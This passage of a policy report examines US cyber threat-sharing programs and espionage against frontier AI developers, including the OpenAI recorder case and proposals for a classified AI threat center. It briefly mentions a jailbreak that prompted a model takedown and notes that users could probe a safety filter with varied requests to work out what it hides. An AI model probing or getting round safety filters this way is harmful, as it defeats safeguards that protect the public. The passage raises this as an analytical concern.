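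In return, the utility must let outsiders see data from its network, whereas a DIB CS Program member can receive warnings while sending only the incident reports its contracts require. E-ISAC is also part of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which enforces the industry's mandatory security standards, so a utility might fear that its data would lead to a fine. To address this, E-ISAC keeps its work separate from enforcement and gets a company's consent before disclosing anything that identifies it. Participants also still own their data, according to E-ISAC's *Information Sharing Guide* (2026).

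Michael Ball, E-ISAC's chief executive, told a House subcommittee that CRISP's participants serve more than 90% of US electricity customers (Ball, 2025, *Testimony of Michael Ball*). At most a few percent of eligible companies have joined the DIB CS Program, but that figure is a share of companies, not customers. One large utility can serve millions of households, so CRISP could reach 90% of customers with a minority of utilities. The DIB CS Program's share would also be much higher if measured by defense spending, because the largest contractors were among its first members.

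Participants pay a fee, but E-ISAC's guide does not list the amount. Through a program called CRISP +30, the Energy Department has helped smaller utilities join since 2018, mostly cooperatives and town-owned utilities. Ball put the program's previous funding at about $3 million a year. If the name refers to 30 additional utilities, that is about $100,000 a year for each. Oil and gas companies can also join, following a pilot that began in 2018.

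Ball's best evidence that the program works is his testimony that CRISP began reporting on Volt Typhoon to its participants in October 2022, seven months before Microsoft and US agencies did so publicly. Volt Typhoon is a Chinese group that seeks lasting access to American infrastructure so that it can disrupt that infrastructure later.

Volt Typhoon mostly uses tools already on its victims' computers, so it leaves few malicious files for a signature to match. It also routes its traffic through hijacked home and small-office routers, whose addresses look harmless. A filter that checks for known malicious files would miss most of this activity, but an analyst who can see traffic from many utilities has a better chance of noticing it.

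Still, this is only one case, reported by the head of the organization that manages the program, who was asking Congress to fund part of it. He did not say how many utilities found the hackers on their networks as a result, or how many removed them. The group had been active since mid-2021, more than a year before CRISP first reported on it. Ball also noted that no cyberattack has ever cut off electricity in North America, but this was already true before the program began, so it is not evidence that the program works. Neither his testimony nor E-ISAC's guide cites an independent evaluation.

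The program also benefits from the mandatory standards, which another industry might lack. They require utilities to control access to important systems, install security updates and prepare for incidents. A utility that already does these things can act on a warning about a suspicious server more easily than the small defense contractors in RAND's study could.

### The National Security Agency's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center

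NSA set up its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center in 2020 to work directly with companies. NSA says the center offers free services to any company that has a Defense Department contract or access to the department's non-public information. Eligibility for the DIB CS Program is narrower because a company must also have covered defense information on its own system.

The center offers four services:

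- **Protective domain name service.** This blocks connections to hostile sites by the same basic method as the sinkholes in the 2011 trial. DC3 describes the lists of sites as a mixture of commercial data and NSA's own.
- **Scanning from outside.** NSA looks for flaws in the company's systems that are visible from the internet. It tells the company which to fix first, giving priority to serious flaws and those hackers are already exploiting.
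- **Automated penetration testing.** Software attacks the company's internal network to find weaknesses, and the company can run it again to check that its repairs worked.
- **Threat intelligence.** NSA's analysts exchange non-public threat information and questions with the company's own analysts over a secure channel.

The domain name service probably does not use classified indicators, since the inspectors general found that the Defense Department, which includes NSA, shared none with companies in 2023 or 2024. NSA presumably clears the domain names for release before loading them. To use the service, a company changes a setting on its network. It does not have to read reports, so the service suits firms with no security staff.

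The most recent public enrollment figures appear to be from fiscal year 2024. NSA (2024) counted more than 1,300 industry partners, including large contractors and companies that provide internet and security services. It reported that 1,000 companies had enrolled in the free services, which are mainly for small businesses.

The DIB CS Program took about 16 years to reach 1,000 members, while NSA's services took four. This may be because NSA never required a clearance, or because a busy company may prefer a tool that blocks attacks to reports about them. NSA's *DIB Cybersecurity Services* gives some support for the second explanation. It puts enrollment in the threat intelligence service at only "hundreds", so many customers seem to have taken the tools without it. But even with no clearance requirement and with NSA doing most of the work, the services reach only about 1% of the more than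 100,000 companies NSA counts in the defense industry.

NSA also tries to reach companies that never enroll. If it warns a software maker about a flaw and the maker fixes it, everyone who installs the update benefits. NSA says this kind of work has protected billions of devices worldwide, though it doesn't explain how it counted them.

Most of the results the National Security Agency reports for its program are counts of activity. For example, its domain name service blocked 10 billion connections to malicious or suspicious sites, according to SecurityWeek's *NSA Blocked 10 Billion Connections to Malicious and Suspicious Domains*, an article on the agency's 2023 report. The number of attacks must be far smaller, because one infected computer can try to reach the same site thousands of times a day.

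According to the 2024 report, NSA blocked over 3.4 million threats for a group of more than 20 companies that supply US forces in Europe, and 3.2 million of those (94%) matched its own indicators. This at first seems to contradict the disappointing results of the 2011 trial, where the figure was two cases out of 52.

But the trial's evaluators counted only cases where NSA supplied something the companies lacked. The 94% would include domains that were also on a commercial list the company already used. It could also come largely from a few domains that infected computers contacted repeatedly. NSA's data may have improved a great deal since 2011, but the 94% figure isn't enough to establish that.

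Reports of specific fixes are more convincing. NSA extended its services to more than 50 companies that carry cargo and troops for the military. It found that several were running software with known flaws, which hackers were trying to exploit. The companies fixed the software within hours of NSA's warning and confirmed that nobody had broken in. In a small test of the automated penetration service, companies found more than 25,000 weaknesses on their internal networks and quickly fixed thousands of the serious ones.

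In the shipping case, NSA identified both a flaw and hackers trying to use it, so the warning may well have prevented a break-in. But NSA chose which cases to report, and it did not compare its customers with similar companies outside the program. Much of the benefit may also have depended little on classified information, since commercial firms can scan for known flaws too, although NSA may know better which ones foreign hackers are about to use.

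### Automated Indicator Sharing

Homeland Security's Automated Indicator Sharing program, which began in 2016, requires no clearances because the indicators it shares are unclassified. Participants' computers send and receive them automatically, and participation is free. The program still has not done well, which suggests that secrecy is not the main reason companies stay out of sharing programs.

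The number of participants fell from 304 in 2020 to 105 in 2024, and the number outside the federal government fell from 252 to 87, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General. The inspector general blamed the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency for doing too little to recruit new participants. That may be part of the reason, but it does not fully explain why existing participants left. Some may have found the indicators unhelpful or too numerous to sort through, as the Energy Department's industry partners complained.

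The volume of indicators has depended on a few large contributors:

| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

In 2022, a federal agency that had been sharing about 9 million indicators stopped taking part. The number of indicators shared recovered in 2024, mostly because of one cybersecurity company, which supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants. If that company left, the number could fall sharply again.

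The exchange costs about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $9,500 per participant. The inspector general asked 135 participants for their views, and only ten replied, all of them private organizations. They found it useful, but those who replied are probably more enthusiastic than those who didn't. When the audit came out in September 2025, the agency had no immediate plans to close the exchange. It agreed to evaluate the costs and benefits by June 2026.

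The following table compares these programs with the DIB CS Program's classified feed and the 2011 trial.

| Program | Who holds the secret | Who acts on it | What the company must have | Evidence of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIB CS Program's classified feed | Members with clearances | The member | A facility clearance, approved storage, a communications-security account and access to secure systems | No published figures on use or results |
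| 2011 trial | Internet providers and some contractors | Usually the provider | A place among the selected contractors | Two of 52 detected cases depended on NSA's data |
| Enhanced Cybersecurity Services (closed in 2023) | Approved internet providers | The provider | A contract with a provider | No published results, and the agency judged the costs too high |
| CRISP | Government and its analysts, with some sharing to participants | The utility, after a warning | A monitoring device and, usually, money for the fee | Warnings about Volt Typhoon seven months before the public ones, according to the program's manager |
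| NSA's free services | NSA | NSA's domain name service, or the company after a warning | A defense contract or access to non-public defense information | Counts of blocked connections and some timely repairs, all reported by NSA |
| Automated Indicator Sharing | Nobody, since the indicators are unclassified | The participant | A signed agreement and a connection to the exchange | Favorable comments from ten participants, but a 65% fall in participation since 2020 |

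## Espionage against AI developers and the government channels open to them

The sharing programs for contractors and utilities mostly look for hackers, but the best-documented thefts from AI companies involve employees, who already have badges and passwords. By December 2026 the US government had several channels to frontier AI developers, but no public evidence shows that it regularly used any of them to give developers classified warnings about spies or hackers.

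### What developers have to protect, and from whom

Model weights are the most obvious target, but training methods are also valuable. A rival that learns these methods still needs the computers and money to train a model, but it can skip the experiments that failed. Firewalls also cannot stop an engineer from memorizing a method and taking it elsewhere.

Developers also have to protect their plans. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), executives met in the bugged room to discuss research, product plans, technical progress and the company's dealings with the government. Someone listening could learn which research was worth copying.

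The thieves are harder to identify. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said in October 2026 that companies had to be wary of both commercial and state-sponsored espionage. Frudd, writing for The Epoch Times, quotes him as saying that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea all have "significant technical capability", but Clayton did not say that any of them had stolen a model. In a filing before it listed its shares in November, Anthropic said that people using false identities had applied to work there. It also warned that foreign states or competitors could pressure its existing employees.

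### The recording device at OpenAI

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI's security team found a thumb-sized recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. On October 9, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications. He has pleaded not guilty, and the charge remains unproven.

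Security cameras recorded Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he was not authorized to use it. The room itself had no camera in late September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man* (2026). OpenAI then installed one, which allegedly recorded him checking behind the television. In a caption, KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* describes a picture dated October 5 as showing him planting a device. But OpenAI had found the recorder five days earlier, so the Los Angeles Times' description fits the timeline better.

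Prosecutors also cite questions about recording speech and encrypting a memory card, which someone typed into an AI chatbot through an account linked to Alfozan's wife. A bag in another room held his wallet and a second, similar recorder, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI called the conference-room device "sophisticated", but the complaint describes a small computer board with a microphone, sold on Amazon for $24.

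At first it was unclear whether Alfozan had recorded anything, because OpenAI recovered no files from the recorder's memory card. In November, a prosecutor told the court that investigators had found 540 recordings on one of his devices, including dozens of OpenAI meetings, as well as trade-secret material on his computer. The recordings are the stronger evidence. The trade-secret material matters mainly if the computer was his own, because an engineer's work computer would contain trade secrets anyway. OpenAI had said in October that it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

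The evidence that a foreign government was involved is thin, although officials described the case as a matter of national security from the start. Metz and Mekelburg reported in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail* that prosecutors told the court a member of the Saudi royal family had been trying to recruit Alfozan for an AI project. The Saudi consulate offered to pay his entire bond. In November, however, prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*.

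Magistrate Judge Alex Tse had refused bail on October 19, but on November 24 he ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said. The next day, prosecutors asked a judge to send Alfozan back to jail, and the court scheduled a hearing for December 3. His trial is due to begin on January 20, 2027, though his lawyers plan to seek a delay.

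A list of hostile internet addresses would probably not have helped anyone find a recorder behind a television. A warning about Alfozan might have helped, but only if the government had already suspected him, and no public information suggests that it did.

### Other cases

The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, is the strongest proven one. Over about a year, he copied to his personal account more than 500 confidential files describing the hardware and software of the data centers where Google trains large AI models. He also started an AI company in China. Prosecutors said that while he was there promoting it, an intern scanned his badge at Google to make him appear to be at work.

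In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage, which requires proof that he meant to help a foreign government. In August the judge threw out the espionage verdict, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), because the evidence could not show that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit during the period in question. On September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to just under a year in prison for the theft, which he called a "systematic, brazen effort", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The State Department later sanctioned Ding's business network while he was appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

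A third case is further from frontier AI. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* announces charges against three engineers. The indictment alleges that they took secrets from Google and other firms and moved confidential data to places including Iran.

None of these cases involves a proven theft of a frontier model's weights, and the government has not proved that a foreign state was behind the conduct in either of the first two. Employees probably do a smaller share of the spying than these cases suggest. The FBI can arrest an engineer in San Francisco far more easily than a hacker in Beijing, and a developer that finds a hacker on its network has little reason to announce it. Network break-ins could therefore be more common than insider theft and still rarely reach court.

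### Hiring from the intelligence agencies

AI developers are strengthening their own defenses against spies. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence for "internal risk" jobs that involve monitoring its own staff. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) attributes this to a Financial Times report based on a person familiar with each company's plans.

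Some of the appointments are public. Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, became OpenAI's head of corporate security in August 2025. Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former NSA director, sits on OpenAI's board. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, who was twice the CIA's deputy director. Companies have also tightened security at their offices. OpenAI has installed turnstiles and "tented spaces", and at Meta even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit the building that houses its main AI lab.

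Former officials know how foreign intelligence services recruit people and whom to call in Washington. But they cannot legally share classified information from their old jobs with colleagues who lack clearances, and having held those jobs does not entitle them to see new classified information. Their contacts may get a company's questions answered faster, but a small developer without a former official on its board does not get this help.

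### What the government offers now

The oldest arrangement is with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, then called the US AI Safety Institute. In August 2024, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it test their major models before and after release. Its main job is to assess what models can do rather than to warn developers about theft.

In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan proposed an information-sharing center for AI, led by the Department of Homeland Security and modeled on existing centers in other industries, such as the one for electricity companies. It would share warnings about AI security across critical infrastructure, so utilities and hospitals that use AI would benefit as well as the companies that build it. It is unclear whether the center had opened by December 2026.

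NSA set up an AI Security Center in 2023 within its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. The AI center publishes advice on securing AI systems and works with companies. Developers that qualify can also use the collaboration center's free services, including its exchange of threat intelligence.

The White House became more directly involved in 2026. On June 5, President Trump signed a national security memorandum that gave agencies 120 days to build partnerships with industry on sharing threat intelligence, testing models together, vetting personnel and securing data centers. If the 120 days began at signing, the deadline was October 3. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that in August the White House was working with companies on safety measures it did not disclose. Lawmakers criticized the administration's approach as "ad-hoc".

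On September 29 Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord. It calls for internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can enforce it in court, according to NDTV Profit's *"Robust Internal Control"* (2026). Trump then created the Super Intelligence Force, with Clayton in charge. At its first meeting, in mid-October, the force planned how to carry out the accord, commissioned a study of AI risks and set up committees.

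The following table sets out what is publicly known about whether these channels carry classified threat information.

| Channel | Which way information goes | Classified threat information for developers? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department testing agreements | Developers give access to models and get test results back | Apparently not | Hersman describes the center's evaluations as unclassified |
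| Proposed information-sharing center for AI | Both ways, if it opens | Unknown | The plan describes its purpose only in general terms |
| NSA | Both ways | No classified indicators in 2023 or 2024, unknown since | The inspectors general's joint review |
| Partnerships under the June memorandum | Both ways, if agencies build them | Unknown | No published results |
| Safety measures discussed in August | Unknown | Unknown | The measures are undisclosed |
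| White House accord | Companies to their auditors | None reported | Press accounts of its terms |
| Super Intelligence Force | Unclear | None reported | Frudd's account of its first meeting |

The government would not necessarily announce classified briefings, and the August measures may include some. AI developers may also employ some of the people whom Homeland Security and the FBI have cleared to receive threat warnings. But occasional briefings for a few executives would be little more than the Pentagon gave contractors' chief executives in 2007.

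One partial precedent for using classified knowledge in a developer's product comes from the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after US nuclear weapons. The agency tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks, and in August 2025 Anthropic described how the two had then built a filter that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. The agency's experts knew what to look for, and the filter could run on Anthropic's ordinary systems. The filter addresses misuse of a model but would not help Anthropic stop someone from stealing it.

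OpenAI's leaders used the conference room with the recorder in it to brief government officials, according to the Los Angeles Times. Nothing suggests that those briefings were classified, but the case helps explain why the government discusses secrets with a company only in approved rooms.

### Proposals for a classified channel

In its March 2025 recommendations to the White House for the AI Action Plan, Anthropic asked for classified and unclassified channels between frontier developers and the intelligence agencies, covering ordinary cyber threats and foreign misuse of AI models. It also asked the government to speed up clearances for people in the industry. The information-sharing center in the July plan partly met the request for channels, but the plan did not commit the government to a classified channel with developers.

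Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which counters weapons of mass destruction, made a more detailed proposal in July 2026. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) argues for an "AI Threat Fusion Center" where cleared government and company staff would work together on classified systems. Hersman calls it the "bidirectional, classified channel that is missing today".

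Her main concern is that hostile states or groups will use AI models to develop biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Companies can sell a model without knowing which steps in making a weapon give a hostile program the most trouble. Intelligence agencies may know that but cannot see what people ask the model. The center would join the two, roughly as follows:

1. An intelligence agency learns that a foreign weapons program is stuck on a particular technical problem.
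2. At the center, cleared employees of a developer test on a classified computer whether their model would help solve it.
3. If it would, the developer trains a filter to catch requests about that problem.
4. The filter flags a group of accounts, and the developer reports them to the center. Analysts there check whether they belong to the weapons program.

The last step matters because developers already find misuse that interests the government. According to Frudd, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Iran had used the company's models to track US Navy ships.

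Hersman blames several obstacles for the lack of sharing. The most useful information about threats is highly classified, and existing bodies lack the legal authority and secure computers to share it. They also cannot keep enough people with sufficiently high clearances. The government and the companies have no standard procedures for working together, so they improvise in each crisis. Trust between them is also low. She sees the June memorandum as an opportunity but thinks it focuses on cyber threats and treats partnerships as one-off arrangements.

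Her account is plausible, and most of the obstacles resemble those that kept defense contractors from receiving classified information. But she is arguing for a new institution, and the government could remove some of the obstacles without one, for example by giving security clearances to more people at the developers and providing secure rooms for them to work in.

The center would also face a problem familiar to defense contractors, because the filter in step 3 has to run on the unclassified servers that customers use. A user could try many slightly different requests, see which ones the model refuses, and work out what the intelligence agency is worried about. The agency might therefore insist on a vaguer filter that also blocks legitimate researchers. The nuclear filter suggests that the two sides can sometimes compromise, but they would have to do so for each secret.

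The center might not do much about espionage either. Hersman notes that companies and the government already have better arrangements for sharing information about cyberattacks, at least at the unclassified level, and she wants the center to leave that work to others. A developer worried mainly about the theft of its model weights would get more from the threat-intelligence partnerships in the June memorandum, if agencies build them.

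Other groups have made similar proposals. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wants a single federal "fusion point" for information about AI risks, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology has argued for sharing national-security intelligence with frontier developers. The idea has support among policy experts, but none of these groups has tested it.

### The government's disputes with Anthropic

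Anthropic has asked for classified warnings more clearly than most companies, but it has also had the worst public disputes with the government. The Pentagon has designated it a supply-chain risk, which could limit its access to government contracts. The administration says the designation is necessary to keep the military ready and in control of sensitive technology. Anthropic says the designation is unjustified and links it to its refusal to loosen its restrictions on uses such as surveillance and autonomous weapons.

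Newsmax reported in April 2026 that a federal appeals court had declined to block the designation, which left it in place but did not necessarily settle whether it was lawful. It is unclear whether the designation was still in force in December. In the same period, Anthropic was talking directly with US officials about Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. One part of the government was therefore consulting the company about a security threat while another was treating it as a risk.

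The second dispute began on June 12, when the government forced Anthropic to take down Mythos 5, a later model, and Fable 5, a version of it with more safeguards. The government acted because of a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow and not universal. The two sides reached an agreement, and Anthropic restored access on June 30.

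Hersman calls the government's conduct "seemingly punitive and arbitrary" and blames the dispute partly on the lack of shared facts. A classified channel might have helped. If, say, an intelligence agency had seen a hostile group using the jailbreak, the government had no established way to tell Anthropic, and knowing this would have made the order look more reasonable to the company. If the government had no such evidence, Anthropic would have learned that through the channel and had a stronger case for keeping its models available.

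The disputes also give developers a reason to tell the government less. A company that discovers a jailbreak now has to consider that it could lose 18 days of sales by reporting it. It might also worry that the Pentagon will use a report of a break-in as evidence that the company is a risk. Anthropic still signed the White House accord in September, so relations had not collapsed. But nobody can enforce that accord, and signing it is much easier for Anthropic than reporting its own security failures to the Pentagon, which blacklisted it.

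## Whether the program's design would work for frontier AI developers

Some frontier AI developers can probably join the DIB CS Program already, because they do work for the Defense Department. But the program would mainly protect the department's documents on the developers' networks, and only occasionally their model weights. Parts of its design would also fit them poorly, because there are few of them, they compete with one another, and some of the people trying to steal from them may be their own employees.

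### Which developers could join now

Under the eCFR text, a defense contractor is anyone outside the government who has accepted "any type of agreement or order" to provide the department with research, supplies or services, so a developer does not need an ordinary procurement contract to count as one. The developer must also own or operate an unclassified system that holds covered defense information.

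In May 2026 the War Department announced agreements with eight companies to run their AI on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. All eight are almost certainly contractors as the regulation defines the term. But the agreements do not show that the companies meet the second condition. DefenseScoop (2026) quotes the department as saying the AI will run in the department's "Impact Level 6" and "Impact Level 7" environments, which are for classified work. The companies can do this work without putting any covered defense information on their own systems.

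A developer would still qualify if the work left restricted documents on its office network. For example, if the department emailed OpenAI's engineers a restricted description of a military network so that they could fit a model to it, OpenAI would meet the condition once an engineer saved the file on a company server. This probably happens often, but the announcement doesn't mention it. Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX do so much other defense work that they very likely hold such files. It is harder to tell whether Reflection, a young start-up, does.

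Anthropic probably cannot join the program. It was once a defense contractor, and says its models began supporting the military on classified networks in June 2024. But the Pentagon issued supply-chain designations against it under two separate laws, and MeriTalk reported that by April 2026 the company was shut out of Defense Department contracts but could still work with other agencies. A federal judge ruled against one designation in August, when the other was still before an appeals court, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

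The only account of what happened next is *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), from Freedom Bunker, a site that reposts news. It says that the appeals court upheld the second designation 2–1 in September, and it quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, as saying on November 20 that Anthropic's models were still "definitely" a risk.

### Whether the program would protect model weights

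Commercial weights would count as covered defense information only if the government restricted them and they were connected to the developer's work for the department.

A developer's model weights may well have the required connection to an agreement with the department, because the definition includes information that a contractor has "used" to perform an agreement, and a developer that runs its commercial model for the department uses the weights. But the weights are probably not restricted in the way the definition requires, because a general-purpose model is not technical information with a military application that the government controls, and a developer's wish to keep its weights secret is not enough.

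A model adapted for the Defense Department could meet both conditions. If the department pays a developer to retrain a commercial model on restricted targeting manuals, the new weights are technical information with a military use. But the program's purpose would not extend to the original model, even if it were stored on an adjacent server, and a thief who copied the original would get most of the same abilities.

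The program could also help protect model weights stored on a covered system. A system is covered if it processes covered defense information. If defense officials paste restricted drawings into a model on the developer's own unclassified servers, those servers are covered. The developer could then use the program's indicators to defend the servers, which hold a copy of the weights. The cluster where the developer trains its next model would not be covered, because the drawings never reach it.

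### The contractual tie and voluntary entry

The contract benefits both sides by giving the department a reason to spend defense money on the company's security and requiring the company to report break-ins within 72 hours. But the department can end the contract for reasons unrelated to espionage. Foreign intelligence services were still interested in Anthropic's weights after the Pentagon stopped buying from the company.

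The president's national security memorandum of June 5 could make such breaks more common. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026) directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies on military AI. One of those policies is that no company should be able to stop the military from using an AI system that the military depends on. The White House apparently realized that ending a contract could cut off warnings, because sharing threat intelligence is one of the listed grounds for an exception. But agency heads do not have to grant exceptions, and any exception can last at most a year.

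Other agencies already work with developers without buying anything from them. The Commerce Department's testing agreements cover five developers, including Anthropic, and the newer agreements allow testing in classified environments, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* noted that the Pentagon had left Anthropic out of its own deals the week before. Meta was in neither set of agreements in May, so a program that depended on either would have left Meta out.

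Voluntary entry is more likely to work with frontier AI developers than it was with 80,000 defense contractors, because there are few enough developers for an official to call them all in an afternoon. Companies that choose to join may also share information more candidly than companies required to join.

One company's refusal to join would matter more among AI developers than among defense contractors. Contractors hold different secrets, so each new member protects some that the others don't hold. If six AI developers have models of about equal strength and only five join, a foreign service that steals from the sixth still gets a frontier model. Joining would help the five members protect their own businesses, but the country may be little safer.

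### Anonymous reports from a handful of companies

Removing a company's name from a report hides its identity reasonably well in a program with 1,300 members, where "an aircraft supplier" could describe hundreds of them. Among six AI developers, each can rule itself out, leaving five candidates. If the report adds that the hackers attacked a cluster of Google-designed chips, most readers will guess the company on the first try.

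DC3 would have to remove a lot of detail to prevent this, possibly including the type of chip, the date and the name of the software the hackers broke into. Other developers might then be unable to tell whether they had the same weakness.

Including cloud providers, chip designers and data-center operators in the program would make it harder to identify which company had reported an attack, because a report from "a technology company" might come from any of 60 firms. But some attacks, such as an attempt to copy weights during training, could only happen to a developer, so the other developers would still recognize that the report came from one of them.

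The companies could instead agree to share reports under their own names, with penalties for misusing the reports. In a group of six, this is probably more realistic than assuming nobody can guess which company filed a report. Anthropic would find this agreement harder to keep because it now has public shareholders, who might sell their shares if a report leaked.

### Foreign staff and clearances

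Under the program's citizenship rule, a developer with nine foreign citizens on its 30-person security team would need the government's approval to show them even an unclassified list of hostile addresses. It would also need approval to send the list to a night shift in London. The government could manage case-by-case exceptions for six companies, but approving them would be slow during an attack.

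The citizenship restriction is reasonable, because a foreign service with one person on a developer's security team could read the warnings and learn which of its servers the United States has found. But citizenship is a crude test of loyalty. Linwei Ding's employer could not have told from his passport whether to trust him, and a foreign service can also recruit Americans.

The government normally gives clearances only to citizens. It also examines foreign ownership before it clears a company, so developers with large overseas investors may face a longer review. Companies that put models on classified networks probably have cleared employees already, but those employees install AI for the department and may not help defend the company's own network.

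A developer might need only three or four cleared people to receive warnings. A cleared security chief could have her staff block a whole hosting company without telling them why. It would be harder to have them search a month of records for an address classified Secret, because she would have to tell them the address. Clearing only a few executives would therefore keep costs down, but it would leave much of the work to people who can't be told what they are looking for.

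### What indicators would add

Frontier developers are more like the large contractors in the 2011 trial than like a parts maker with 40 employees. They can afford to buy commercial threat data and hire people to study it, and Google and Microsoft sell such data themselves.

Even the trial's rate of two cases in 52 could be worthwhile for a developer. If a developer detected 25 serious attacks a year and the same share held, NSA's data would account for about one of those detections. Stopping one attempt to copy a frontier model's weights could justify many years of useless warnings, since nobody can recall stolen copies. But nothing shows that the one case would be such an attempt.

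The program's ban on building its information into products would also keep developers from using indicators where they might help most. Suppose DC3 sends OpenAI an address that a hostile group uses. OpenAI could block it at the firewall of a covered office network, but would need permission to block it from ChatGPT. A defense contractor loses little by this rule, because hackers do not usually use its products. They do use AI products for their work, so a developer's product is one of the best places to catch them.

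Developers may also know more about some threats than the government does, because their models find software flaws and the developers can see what users ask for. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a separate White House executive order, directed the Treasury in June to form a clearinghouse with the AI industry to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. The clearinghouse deals with a different problem from espionage, but a developer could reasonably ask why it should join another program just to receive addresses.

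### Warnings about people

The DIB CS Program has no process designed for warnings about employees. The regulation defines a cyber incident as an action "taken through the use of computer networks", which does not include a foreign officer trying to recruit an engineer in person. The definition of the information the government may share is open-ended, so DC3 could probably send a warning about recruitment. But DC3 would have to decide whom to tell, and no automatic filter could use the warning.

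General warnings would fit the program quite well. DC3 could, for example, tell every member that a foreign service is approaching engineers through a fake investment firm. Fake applicants, such as those Anthropic has reported, also leave traces that companies can compare, much like indicators. Several developers might receive the same résumé photograph or bank account number under different names.

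A warning that names someone is useful to only one of the six developers, and sending it to the other five could ruin an innocent person's career. The developer that receives it needs a very small group of people who can check the claim quietly, such as Anthropic's internal-risk staff. The memorandum goes further than Part 236 here, because it allows agencies to help willing companies vet their personnel.

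### One government in three roles

Defense contractors are used to having the Pentagon as both customer and security adviser. This has advantages, since the department knows a contractor's work and is itself harmed if hackers steal it. Under Section 236.6, membership also should not create an unfair advantage or disadvantage in competitions for contracts.

That promise covers only competitions, so a developer could still fear that the Pentagon will use a break-in report against it in other ways. The department has also considered measures much stronger than denying a contract. According to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic's Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026), Anthropic's prospectus says the department suggested using the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry, to make the company drop its limits on military use.

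NSA's roles overlap even more. Under the June executive order, its director decides which models are "covered frontier models" based on their hacking abilities. Under the memorandum, its AI Security Center is supposed to help developers protect themselves. NSA is also part of the department that buys the models. A developer might therefore tell NSA about a weakness in its defenses shortly before NSA decides whether its next model is covered.

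The order says that its section on frontier models does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval before release. But the law firm Skadden advised clients in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) that the voluntary framework could become a foundation for "more substantial federal oversight". A later president could also replace the order.

Separate offices and written limits on the use of reports would help. Electric utilities share data with a body that belongs to their regulator, so sharing can work even when the roles overlap. AI developers may be harder to reassure, because they lack the utilities' years of experience with such a separation and recently saw the government take two models offline.

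### One warning through three designs

Suppose a US intelligence agency intercepts a message from a foreign officer posing as a venture capitalist. He tells his headquarters that an engineer on an AI developer's training team has accepted $40,000 in "consulting fees" and will upload files to partner-docs.example. The agency classifies the message Top Secret because very few people could have known its contents.

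**A portal like DIBNet.** The classified side of DIBNet goes only up to Secret, so the agency must first approve a less revealing version.

1. The agency may refuse, because the foreign officer would know which message the Americans had read. The FBI may also want to watch the engineer before anyone alerts his employer.
2. If the agency agrees, DC3 still cannot post the engineer's name where rival developers would read it. It posts a warning that foreign officers are posing as investors.
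3. The developer's cleared security chief reads this. She does not learn that the target works for her. She reminds all staff to report unusual offers, and the engineer gets the reminder too.

DC3 could instead tell her the name by phone. She could then act, but the portal would not have helped. She also could not enter the name in the company's unclassified monitoring software with a note explaining why.

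**A cleared provider's filter.** The agency gives the domain name to the developer's internet provider, whose cleared staff load it into a filter. When the engineer tries to upload files from the office, the filter blocks the connection. The provider knows that someone at the developer tried to reach a hostile site. The developer may learn only that the provider blocked something, and neither company learns about the money.

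The filter is the fastest of the three designs, and it might save the first batch of files. But the engineer can tell the officer that the site does not work, and the officer can register another one the same day. He can also carry the files home on a memory card, where the filter has no effect. A provider cannot interview an employee or take away his password. The government would have to rebuild this service as well, since it closed the last one in 2023. (The 2024 rule still invites DIB CS Program members to join it.)

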